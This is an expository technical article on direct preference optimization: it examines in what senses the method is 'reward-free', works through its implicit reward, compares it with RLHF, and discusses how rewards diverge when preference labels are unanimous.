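# Whether direct preference optimization really dispenses with a scalar reward

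## Learning from comparisons, and what "reward-free" can mean

Developers first train a language model on large amounts of text, after which it can continue almost any passage, good or bad. They then train it further to give the kind of answers people want. Much of this later training uses comparisons, in which a person, or another model standing in for a person, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Preference optimization is the general name for methods that use these choices to change a model's behavior.

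Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known of these methods. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a way to skip two steps that were then standard: training a second model to score responses, and running reinforcement learning on the scores. DPO is routine by 2026, and *WildTrace* (2026) lists it as one of the three typical parts of a language model's later training, though *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) shows that several of the year's leading models rely on other methods instead. DPO's derivation starts by assuming that every response has a reward, yet many papers call the method "reward-free". Whether that label fits depends on what it means.

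### From a choice to a score

Suppose a person reads two responses to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" Response A explains the scattering of sunlight in two correct sentences. Response B runs to four paragraphs and gets the physics slightly wrong. The person picks A. The dataset records only the prompt, the winner and the loser. It contains no numerical score and doesn't show how much better A was or whether either response was good. Such data is attractive because, as Rafailov and colleagues note, relative judgments are often easier to collect than answers written by experts.

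The policy, written π, is the model being trained. It assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the tokens before it. The reference policy, πref, is a fixed starting model that the policy should not move too far from during training. It is usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate well-written answers.

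Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns comparisons into a new policy in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. This number, the scalar reward r(x, y), is meant to measure how well response y answers prompt x. In the second stage, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Lambert and Timbers treat as the canonical case, used this method in March 2022.

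The usual algorithm for the second stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far any one update can move the policy. PPO commonly adds a critic. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the critic predicts what score to expect, so that each update depends on whether a response did better or worse than that. RLHF therefore requires training more than one model and sampling from the policy throughout the second stage. Rafailov and colleagues gave this as one of their main reasons for looking for something simpler.

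### The Bradley–Terry model

Getting a number out of choices that contain none takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It makes the probability of choosing A over B depend on their rewards as follows:

P(A preferred to B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

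Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a 50% preference. If A's reward exceeds B's by 0.847, the preference for A is 1/(1 + exp(−0.847)), which is about 1/1.43, or 70%. A difference of 2 gives 88%.

To fit a reward model, the developer runs this calculation backwards, adjusting r until the choices in the dataset are as probable as possible. This means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). If seven out of ten people pick A over B, the best-fitting value of r(A) − r(B) on that evidence alone is log(7/3), or about 0.847.

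The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rewards of 0.847 and 0 predict a 70% preference for the first response, and so do rewards of 100.847 and 100. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt therefore changes no predictions, even if the amount differs from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes rewards as identifiable only up to prompt-dependent shifts. So a response that scores 5 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 3 on another, because the comparisons were only between responses to the same prompt.

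The assumption limits which preferences the model can represent. Reward differences add up, so if people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C about 84% of the time. Real people may not. A population could even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no assignment of rewards can reproduce.

### Maximizing reward while staying near the reference

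Once there is a reward, the second stage of RLHF needs a goal. Simply maximizing the expected reward would push the policy toward whatever the reward model happens to score highest, including odd text on which its scores mean little. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

maximize over π: (expected reward of responses drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ πref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/πref(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference rarely produces. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

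This objective has an exact solution, which was known before DPO and takes only a few lines to derive. Fix one prompt. Both terms are averages over responses drawn from π, so they combine into the average of r − β log(π/πref). Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization, of the average of

log(π/πref) − r/β = log[π / (πref · exp(r/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the quantity in the denominator. It would be one if that quantity were a probability distribution, but its values do not add up to 1 across all responses. The remedy is to divide by their sum:

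Z(x) = Σ over all y of πref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Call the normalized distribution q. The thing to minimize is now KL(π ‖ q) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, so the policy cannot affect it. The first is never negative, and it reaches zero only when π equals q. The best policy is therefore

π(y | x) = πref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert goes through the same steps more slowly and describes the result as the reference policy reweighted by reward. Each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that rises with its reward, then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1.

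In the sky example, suppose A and B are the only possible responses, each with a reference probability of one half, and their rewards are 0.847 and 0. With β = 1, the weights are 1.167 and 0.5, Z(x) is 1.667, and the best policy produces A 70% of the time. Halving β raises that to 84%. At β = 0.1, the policy produces A more than 99.9% of the time, although three people in ten would still pick B. A response with zero reference probability keeps zero probability whatever its reward. Adding a constant to both rewards multiplies both weights and Z(x) by the same factor, so the policy doesn't change, just as the predicted choices didn't.

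Nobody can compute the solution this way for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues point out that even estimating it takes a lot of computation. RLHF therefore approaches the optimum by sampling texts from the model and updating it.

### Four senses of "reward-free"

A reward enters this procedure in several places, and a method can remove it from some and leave it in others. "Reward-free" can accordingly mean any of four things:

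1. **No separate reward model.** Developers do not train a second network to score responses.
2. **No reinforcement learning.** Training has no loop in which the policy writes responses and an algorithm reinforces the ones that score well.
3. **No scalar assumed behind preferences.** The case for the method does not require each response to have a number that explains people's choices.
4. **No scalar that training fits and the policy maximizes.** No function from responses to numbers, under whatever name, both gets adjusted to the data and has the trained policy as its optimum.

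Anyone can check the first two by looking at what runs during training. Either can hold without the other. The recipe for Meta's Llama 3, as Lambert and Timbers describe it, uses a reward model to filter sampled responses but has no online reinforcement learning. The recipe for Tülu 3, an open model of the same year, ends with reinforcement learning on answers that a program can verify, so that stage needs no learned reward model.

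To tell whether DPO assumes or fits a scalar reward, we have to read its derivation. The derivation rearranges the solution above to give r = β log(π/πref) + β log Z(x). Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so they share the Z(x) term, and it cancels from the reward difference. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the probability of each recorded choice in terms of the policy and the reference alone, and DPO trains the policy to make those choices probable. DPO is therefore reward-free in its machinery, since it needs no separate scoring network and, in its original form, samples nothing during training.

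Mathematically, direct preference optimization is not reward-free. It still uses the Bradley–Terry model for the probability of each choice, so it assumes a scalar reward behind the preferences. Training also fits such a reward. The implicit reward, β log(π/πref), replaces r in the likelihood used to train a reward model, and the policy is by construction optimal for it. We can recover the implicit reward by working the sky example in reverse. If training with β = 1 moves the policy from 50/50 to 70/30, the implicit rewards are log(0.7/0.5) = 0.336 for A and log(0.3/0.5) = −0.511 for B. They differ by 0.847, the same difference a reward model would learn if A were chosen seven times in ten.

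The DPO loss does not even guarantee the absence of a separate reward model, which depends on how developers use DPO. Mistral's technical report *Ministral 3* (2026) describes an online variant. The current policy generates two responses to each prompt, a separately trained reward model predicts which one people would prefer, and DPO trains the policy on that ranking. The report credits this setup with a significant improvement over the offline version. So a model "trained with DPO" in 2026 may well have been trained using a separate reward model.

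### How papers use the label

Rafailov and colleagues described DPO as "RL-free" and as training "without explicit reward modeling or reinforcement learning". The word "explicit" matters because they also describe DPO as fitting an implicit reward model, and the paper's subtitle is *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

The broader label was in use within a year. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, divided the field into reward-based and reward-free methods and made DPO a representative of the second group. In the same sentence, they described DPO as expressing the reward function through the policy. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) adopted the same division and defined reward-free methods as those that eliminate the reward model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give the most exact definition in a table caption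 in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, where "reward-free" means having no explicit reward model. The label is correct for DPO by that definition, which does not address the scalar underneath.

Other papers use "reward-free" without defining it, often close to equations that contain a reward. In *TLRS-DPO*, Ji and Wan (2026) write out the Bradley–Terry assumption and the implicit reward, then call the resulting loss a "simple, reward-free objective". In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) apply the term both to DPO and to identity preference optimization, a related method with a squared loss. Yet they also class DPO as RLHF with an implicit reward model, and they describe their aim as implicitly deriving a robust reward function.

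According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DPO learns a reward model at its core, but this is "often misunderstood" because the objective appears to train a policy directly. The wording of the papers supports him to a degree. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has "Reward-Free" in its title and the narrower "reward-model-free" in its abstract, while its comparison table lists DPO's reward as "Implicit". One of the two algorithms it proposes includes a safeguard against "implicit reward inflation", the tendency of that reward to keep growing during training.

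## The reward inside direct preference optimization

The exact solution of the RLHF objective turns a reward into a policy. Run backwards, it turns a policy into a reward, and this is how Rafailov and colleagues arrived at the DPO loss. Taking logarithms of both sides of that solution and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/πref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Write w for the response a person preferred and l for the one they rejected. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), which cancels from the difference that the Bradley–Terry model needs:

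r(x, w) − r(x, l) = βh, where h = log[π(w | x)/πref(w | x)] − log[π(l | x)/πref(l | x)]

The quantity h is the log-ratio margin: how much further the policy has raised the log-probability of w, relative to the reference, than that of l. The Bradley–Terry probability that a person picks w is then σ(βh). Putting this into the loss for fitting a reward model gives the DPO loss:

average over the dataset of −log σ(βh)

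Computing the loss takes four log-probabilities per comparison, one for each response under each model. Z cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt. If people compared answers to two different prompts, two different values of Z would remain, and nobody could compute the loss.

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so h is 0, every predicted preference is 50% and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. To predict a 70% preference, βh has to reach 0.847. With β at 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, h must reach about 8.5, so the odds of w against l must grow roughly 4,800-fold. In a long text, this takes only a small change per token. If w has 200 tokens and the probability of l stays the same, raising the probability of each token in w by about 4% is enough.

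### What one training step does

For a single comparison, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights is

−β · σ(−βh) · [∇ log π(w | x) − ∇ log π(l | x)]

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−βh) scales this update and equals the probability that the implicit reward currently gives to the wrong choice. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0.1 for a pair whose recorded choice the model predicts with 90% confidence, and 0.9 for a pair it gets wrong with the same confidence.

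Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version without this factor, which raises log π(w | x) and lowers log π(l | x). On summarization, it produced text that kept repeating the word "when". A log-probability can fall without limit, and the unweighted version keeps lowering it with the same weight even when the model is already very unlikely to produce the rejected response. In DPO, that weight shrinks as the margin grows.

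The upward push on h weakens as h grows, but h stops rising only because people disagree. Suppose seven people in ten prefer w and three prefer l. The seven comparisons push h up with a total force proportional to 7σ(−βh), and the three push it down with 3σ(βh). These forces balance when the implicit reward difference, βh, equals log(7/3), or about 0.847, which is the same difference a reward model would learn. The DPO loss contains no separate KL term that could halt training earlier. β only sets how far the policy must move to express a given reward difference. If all ten people prefer w, nothing opposes the upward push, and the implicit reward difference grows without limit.

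### Which reward DPO selects

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent, and place them in the same class, when their difference depends only on the prompt. Lemmas 1 and 2 of their paper prove that, as in the sky example, all rewards in a class predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Comparisons therefore can't show which reward in the class is the "true" one, but finding the optimal policy doesn't require knowing this.

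DPO can express only rewards of the form β log(π/πref), but Theorem 1 shows that every class contains one, provided β is positive and the reference gives every response some probability. By the formula for r above, subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward r in the class leaves β log(π/πref), where π is the optimal policy for r. The result stays in the same class because β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt.

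The class also has only one such member. Suppose two rewards in the class both had this form and differed by f(x). Their policies would then differ by the factor exp(f(x)/β) on every response. Since both sets of probabilities must sum to 1, the factor must be 1 and f(x) must be 0. DPO thus selects the member of the class for which Z(x) equals 1.

Take three responses with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, and set β to 1.

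| Response | πref | Reward | πref · exp(reward) | Best policy π | Implicit reward log(π/πref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.97 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.793, whose logarithm is 1.03, and each implicit reward is the original reward minus that amount. Neighboring responses still differ by 1, so the predicted preferences don't change: people prefer B to A 73% of the time and C to A 88% of the time. Starting from rewards of 100, 101 and 102 would produce the same last two columns.

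The selection does change the meaning of a zero reward. The implicit reward is positive when the policy gives a response a higher probability than the reference does, and negative when it gives a lower one. Response B has a higher reward than A, yet its probability falls from 0.300 to 0.292 because C gains so much. B's implicit reward is therefore slightly negative, but that does not mean B is a bad answer.

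The reward in DPO is as precisely defined as the one in a separate reward model, because the classes of rewards that a Bradley–Terry model could learn correspond one-to-one with DPO policies. However, the theorem lets π be any probability distribution, while a real language model uses the same weights for every prompt and response, so it can't set each probability independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), by Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, examines this restricted case, in which the rewards that DPO can express may not include the one that generated the preferences, even if people follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

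Suppose, in a crude version of the table, that the model can shift probability between A and the other two responses but can't alter the ratio of B to C, which stays at 3 to 2. Then B and C always have the same implicit reward, and DPO cannot represent rewards of 0, 1 and 2. RLHF with the correct rewards would give B and C a combined probability of 80%. DPO would give them 73% if people compared only A with B, and 88% if they compared only A with C. The claim that DPO loses no generality is therefore exact for unrestricted policies, but for real ones it is an approximation whose accuracy depends on the model and the data.

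### When no reward explains the preferences

DPO's match with RLHF does not require people's choices to follow the Bradley–Terry formula, even though the derivation substitutes a policy into that formula. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Their Proposition 4 starts from any preferences and fits a Bradley–Terry reward to them with the usual loss. If that fit has a finite minimizer, the policy that RLHF would derive from the fitted reward is also the policy that minimizes the DPO loss.

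The proof uses the derivation above, which shows that the reward-model loss of any reward r equals the DPO loss of the policy that is optimal for r. Every policy is also optimal for its own implicit reward. If some policy had a lower DPO loss than the policy RLHF produces, its implicit reward would have a lower reward-model loss than the reward RLHF fitted. That is impossible, because RLHF fitted the reward with the lowest loss. The argument holds even if that reward fits the data poorly.

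Suppose preferences form a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, and the three pairs are compared equally often. By symmetry, the best-fitting reward gives all three responses the same score. Since no response has a higher reward than another, RLHF and DPO both return the reference policy, and the recorded preferences have no effect on the result.

Bradley–Terry rewards can fail to match preferences exactly even when the preferences are consistently ordered. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 70% of the time. Rewards that match the first two figures would imply 84% for the third. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.58, 0 and −0.58, which predict 64%, 64% and 76%. DPO and RLHF both reach this fit. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, both give A, B and C probabilities of about 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17.

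DPO can agree with RLHF even when no true scalar reward underlies people's choices. It still fits a scalar reward, and the policy it returns is optimal for that reward rather than for the preferences themselves. Azar and colleagues require a finite minimizer in order to exclude cases where the best fit sends some rewards to infinity.

### Does the match depend on the reference policy?

A more recent paper disputes the equivalence on other grounds. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods optimize the same objective only if the best RLHF policy gives every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. They express this as a condition on the reference:

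log[πref(w | x)/πref(l | x)] > −[r(x, w) − r(x, l)]/β

If the reference policy favors l strongly enough, the KL penalty makes the best RLHF policy favor l too. In that case, according to their Theorem 3.5, RLHF stops at this compromise while DPO keeps pushing the policy toward w, so the two have "fundamentally different objectives".

In a small example, w and l are the only responses, with reference probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. People prefer w 70% of the time, and β is 1. The reward difference is then 0.847 and the logarithm of 0.1/0.9 is −2.197, so the reference violates the condition by a wide margin.

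- **RLHF** multiplies 0.1 by exp(0.847), or 7/3, and leaves 0.9 as it is. The weights are 0.233 and 0.9, and the best policy produces w with probability 0.206.
- **DPO** reaches its minimum where σ(h) = 0.7, so the odds of w against l must grow by a factor of 7/3 from their starting value of 1/9. That makes them 7/27, and the probability of w is again 0.206.

The two optima are the same even though the condition fails. DPO also stops raising the probability of w once it reaches the optimum. Its loss falls from 0.693 at the reference policy to 0.611 at the optimum. If the policy then produced w half the time, the loss would rise to 0.765, which is higher than before training.

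The error is in the half of the proof meant to show that the condition is necessary. This half takes the best RLHF policy, slightly raises the margin on a pair that violates the condition, and computes the change in the DPO loss. But it counts only the comparisons that w wins. In the example, it includes the seven people in ten who prefer w, whose comparisons make a larger margin lower the loss, and leaves out the three whose comparisons make it raise the loss. At the optimum, these two effects cancel exactly. The step also never uses the condition on the reference. If it were valid, it would show that DPO and RLHF also differ on pairs that satisfy the condition, which contradicts the other half of the theorem.

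The paper concedes in its appendix that the substitution behind DPO "holds regardless" of which response the best policy favors. A later formula there gives DPO's optimal log-odds as the reference policy's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β, the same expression the main text gives for RLHF. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) had already derived one formula for both methods. In that formula, the best policy's odds of response w against response l are the reference policy's odds multiplied by [p/(1 − p)] raised to the power 1/β, where p is the share of people who prefer w.

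The DPO loss keeps falling however large the margin grows only when every recorded comparison favors w. In that case, the loss for fitting a reward model also keeps falling, whatever the reference policy. DPO trained on such one-sided records will differ from RLHF supplied with the true, finite reward because the two methods are given different information about people's preferences.

Yang and colleagues are nevertheless right that the optimal policy may favor the response people reject. This is true of both methods, so it doesn't distinguish them. By the formula above, if the reference makes l more probable than w by a factor of exp(c), the optimal policy ranks w higher only if p exceeds σ(βc). In the example, c is log 9 and β is 1, so p would have to exceed 90%. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces the threshold to about 55%, and the same 70% preference then yields a policy that produces w 99.8% of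 the time. The optimal policy can favor the rejected response because the KL penalty holds it near the reference, even when the reference is poor.

They measured how often their condition fails for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, on a standard preference dataset with β at 0.1. It failed for 45.5% of pairs. The reference's log-odds between the two responses had a standard deviation of about 47, while the correction from the reward averaged only 0.20. At this β, a correction of 0.20 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, which under the Bradley–Terry model means people prefer w 50.5% of the time. Either the dataset's pairs are nearly tied, or its reward scores aren't on the Bradley–Terry scale. Because the correction is so small, the 45.5% mostly reflects how often the model already gave the preferred text a lower probability. A realistic 70% preference would give a correction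 of 8.5, which would make the condition hold for some of the failing pairs but is still small compared with a standard deviation of 47.

Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), subtracts a margin from βh inside the loss, so the loss reaches its minimum at a larger βh. The margin is a constant γ times the sum of 1/πref for the two responses. In the two-response example, a γ of about 0.12 would raise the probability of w to 50%. The implicit reward difference would then be 2.2, although the difference implied by the choices is only 0.847. CPO therefore produces the intended ranking by departing from the RLHF optimum.

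That may be a good trade when the reference is bad. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data. They then trained from it with each method and scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chat answers. Adjusted for answer length, DPO's win rates were between 15% and 17%, and CPO's were between 24% and 28%. They did not run RLHF from the same damaged references, so the experiment is evidence for CPO's margin but does not show whether DPO and RLHF diverge.

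### What trained models actually rank higher

Two methods with the same optimum can still produce different policies, because training may not reach that optimum. Rafailov and colleagues saw this in their first experiment, where they trained GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 runs with various settings, DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO could use the classifier's own scores. The exact solution obtains the highest possible reward at a given KL divergence, so PPO must have fallen short of it.

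DPO also falls short in how well the policy itself ranks responses. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they examined scored below 60% on common datasets. The table gives their results on the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of instruction-following comparisons. The last column gives the median accuracy, over a range of β, that each model would have at the optimum given by the formula above.

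| Model | Ranking accuracy | After adjusting for length | At the theoretical optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 54% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% |

These models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are several generations old, so the figures are best read as history. The first column overstates the problem. A text's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so long answers get lower probabilities than short ones, and people often prefer the longer answer. Averaging per token raises every model from a little below chance to a little above it. The last column is generous too. When all raters agreed, the formula would give an infinite ratio, so Chen and colleagues replaced the 100% with a figure just below it. That still implies a preference strong enough to outweigh almost any reference model.

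Chen and colleagues trained three models with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue and tracked individual training pairs. When Pythia 2.8B reached its lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening margins on pairs that were already in the right order.

Their Theorem 4.1 explains why. If the reference model makes the rejected response l more probable than the preferred one by a factor of exp(c), the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the DPO loss on that pair has dropped to −log σ(βc). With β at 0.1 and c at 5, that is 0.47, moderately below the starting value of 0.693. With c at 47, the spread that Yang and colleagues measured, it is 0.009. Training would have to raise the probability that DPO assigns to the recorded preference to 99% before the order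 flipped, and developers normally stop well before that.

*FocalPO* (2025) builds on this finding. DPO's gradient gives extra weight to pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. That effort is wasted if training can't correct them, so FocalPO concentrates on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. However, the implicit rewards and the reference model can rank a pair differently, and DPO's weight depends on the implicit rewards. These are all zero at the start of training, so every pair begins with a weight of 0.5, however well or badly the reference model ranks it.

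Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Early in DPO training, it rose together with the win rate, the rate at which a judge preferred the model's answers to a baseline's. Later, as the weights moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, so a model can learn to order two given texts without getting better at writing its own.

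### What the DPO loss does guarantee

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* what a low DPO loss implies about the policy. They treat DPO as a classifier that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts that people prefer the one with the higher implicit reward. They call its success rate contextual preference accuracy. This is how often the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's is higher under the trained policy than under the reference policy.

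The classifier's accuracy can differ widely from ranking accuracy, as the example with reference probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 shows. At the optimum, the odds of w against l have risen from 0.11 to 0.26. The classifier predicts w and is right 70% of the time, which is the best any predictor could do when people disagree that much. Ranking accuracy on the same pair is zero. Chen and colleagues had drawn the same distinction, calling the classifier's accuracy "reward accuracy", but thought ranking more important in practice because users receive samples from the policy and not from its ratio to the reference. They also described DPO as directly optimizing ranking accuracy. The newer account is more precise on this point, because DPO's loss depends on the change from the reference and does not favor a correct ranking in itself.

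Wills and colleagues show that a predictor's contextual preference accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most the square root of twice its excess loss, which is how far its loss exceeds the lowest any predictor could reach. For example, an excess loss of 0.01 guarantees accuracy within about 14 percentage points of the best. They present this bound as a standard property of the logistic loss and claim only its application to DPO as new.

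Even perfect contextual accuracy does not determine a single policy, because it concerns only the ratios between probabilities. Suppose the reference gives A, B and C a third each, people compare only A with B, and they prefer A 70% of the time. With β at 1, a policy with probabilities 0.47, 0.20 and 0.33 minimizes the DPO loss. A policy with 0.07, 0.03 and 0.90 also minimizes it, even though most of its probability is now on C, which nobody judged. Azar and colleagues construct a similar case for their own loss and recover a single solution by requiring the comparisons to cover every response that the reference can produce.

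The main new result concerns preferences that no scalar reward fits. If people prefer one response to another with probability p, the log-odds of that preference are log[p/(1 − p)]. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these log-odds are differences in reward, so their sum around a triangle, from A to B, B to C and back to A, must be zero. Wills and colleagues call the average squared value of this sum over random triples the triangle-curl. It is zero exactly when the model holds. In the 70% cycle the sum is 3 × 0.847, or 2.54. In the consistent ordering with 70% for each pair it is 0.847, so preferences can depart from the model even when they rank the responses consistently.

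They prove that the lowest excess loss DPO can reach is at most the sum of two terms. The first depends on how closely the network can approximate the best available scores, and it shrinks toward zero as the network grows. The second is the triangle-curl divided by 24, which does not depend on network size. For the 70% cycle, with both responses in each comparison drawn uniformly and independently from the three, the second term is 0.060. The true excess loss of the best scalar is 0.055, so the bound is fairly tight in this case. If the preference probabilities and the model's predictions all stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1, the excess loss also has a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl. A larger model cannot get below this bound, because the limit comes from using a scalar reward.

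For finite datasets, the theory adds two terms. One measures how easily the class of networks could fit random labels, and the other shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The paper has no experiments and leaves a method for estimating the triangle-curl from real data to future work, so nobody can yet use the theory to tell how much DPO loses on a given preference dataset by using a scalar. The theory also requires the log-odds of every preference to be finite, which excludes pairs in which one response always wins.

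## When one response always wins: rewards that grow without limit

Suppose everyone who compares w with l picks w. To match this, the Bradley–Terry model must give that choice a probability of 1. The logistic function approaches 1 but never reaches it, so no finite reward difference is large enough. The best policy multiplies the reference odds of w against l by exp[(r(w) − r(l))/β]. Dividing an infinite difference by any positive β leaves it infinite, so the best policy never produces l. Azar and colleagues used this case to show that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more deterministic.

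The table shows the best policy when the reference produces w and l equally often.

| Share who prefer w | Reward difference | π(w) at β = 1 | π(w) at β = 10 | π(w) at β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.502 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.511 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 0.9999 | 0.72 | 0.523 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A high β works well in every row except the last. At β = 100, the policy produces w 52% of the time if one rater in 10,000 dissents, and every time if none do.

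### Speed and destination

When one response in a pair always wins, the DPO loss keeps falling as the log-ratio margin h grows and never reaches a minimum. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) write in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that β can limit how fast training approaches the degenerate solution but "cannot alter the final destination".

Raising β can greatly slow training. Suppose plain gradient descent adjusts h directly, with a learning rate of 0.01. Each step adds 0.01 · β · σ(−βh) to h. Once βh is large, σ(−βh) is close to exp(−βh), so βh grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a 50% to a 99% chance of producing w takes about 10,000 steps at β = 1 and about 10²⁰ at β = 10, which is too many to run. A large β can therefore limit how far a policy moves in practice, even though it doesn't change the optimum.

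How much β restrains the policy depends on the optimizer. Azar and colleagues trained a toy policy over three responses on three recorded choices (a over b, b over c, and a over c). After 18,000 steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on a at every β they tried. They used Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so its steps stay fairly large as the gradients shrink. This probably explains why a high β restrained the policy so little. Identity preference optimization (IPO), whose squared loss gives the margin a finite target, kept the policy near the reference when β was high.

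DPO also drives a response's probability toward zero if the response loses every comparison it appears in. Azar and colleagues expect this to be the more common problem in real data. When there are many possible responses and few comparisons, some responses will appear only once or twice and never win.

### Why recorded preferences look unanimous

People disagree to some degree about most answers, but a dataset with one label per pair can't record this, because the observed frequency with which w beats l is either 0 or 1. Adding labels helps slowly. If 80% of people prefer w, three independent labels will all favor w 51% of the time, and ten will all favor it 11% of the time. A single label will favor l 20% of the time, and training then pushes just as persistently in the wrong direction.

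Some datasets do collect many votes and then discard the counts. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) gives an example from a collection of Reddit comments, where four replies to a question about sugar in recipes received 101, 15, 14 and 9 votes. DPO uses only which reply won, so it treats 15 against 14 the same as 101 against 9. Ties can disappear in the same way. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) found that the two responses had equal scores in about 17% of preference pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with ratings from a language model.

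One-sided labels make the rewards diverge only if the model can fit all the recorded choices at once. If the reward depended on just two or three features, such as length, a choice for a longer answer on one prompt would oppose a choice for a shorter answer on another, and the two could balance at a finite value. A language model has billions of weights and usually trains on far fewer pairs, so Fisch and colleagues regard a perfect fit as a realistic assumption.

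Theoretical work often rules out unlimited growth by assumption. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), a DPO variant with statistical guarantees, considers only policies with finite log-ratios and assumes that the loss attains its minimum. Cho and colleagues observed the growth when they tracked the implicit reward difference while training LLaMA 7B (2023) on the Reddit data. The difference kept climbing under DPO but leveled off under their own method, which uses the vote counts. They trained for a single pass, so their results don't show where the growth under DPO would end.

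### Is the fault DPO's?

The loss for fitting an explicit reward model to the same labels has no minimum either. If developers could push that loss to its lower limit and then find the best policy for the resulting scores, RLHF would drive the probability of l to zero, just as DPO does.

Azar and colleagues offer an explanation for why RLHF often fares better in practice. Developers never reach the infinite optimum, and they commonly regularize the reward model, so its scores underfit the labels. The reward therefore stays finite, and the KL penalty still has an effect. If the reward model stops at a difference of 3, which corresponds to 95% confidence in w, the best policy produces w 95% of the time at β = 1 and 57% of the time at β = 10, starting from equal odds. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection. Azar and colleagues did not test their explanation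 by varying how well a reward model fits.

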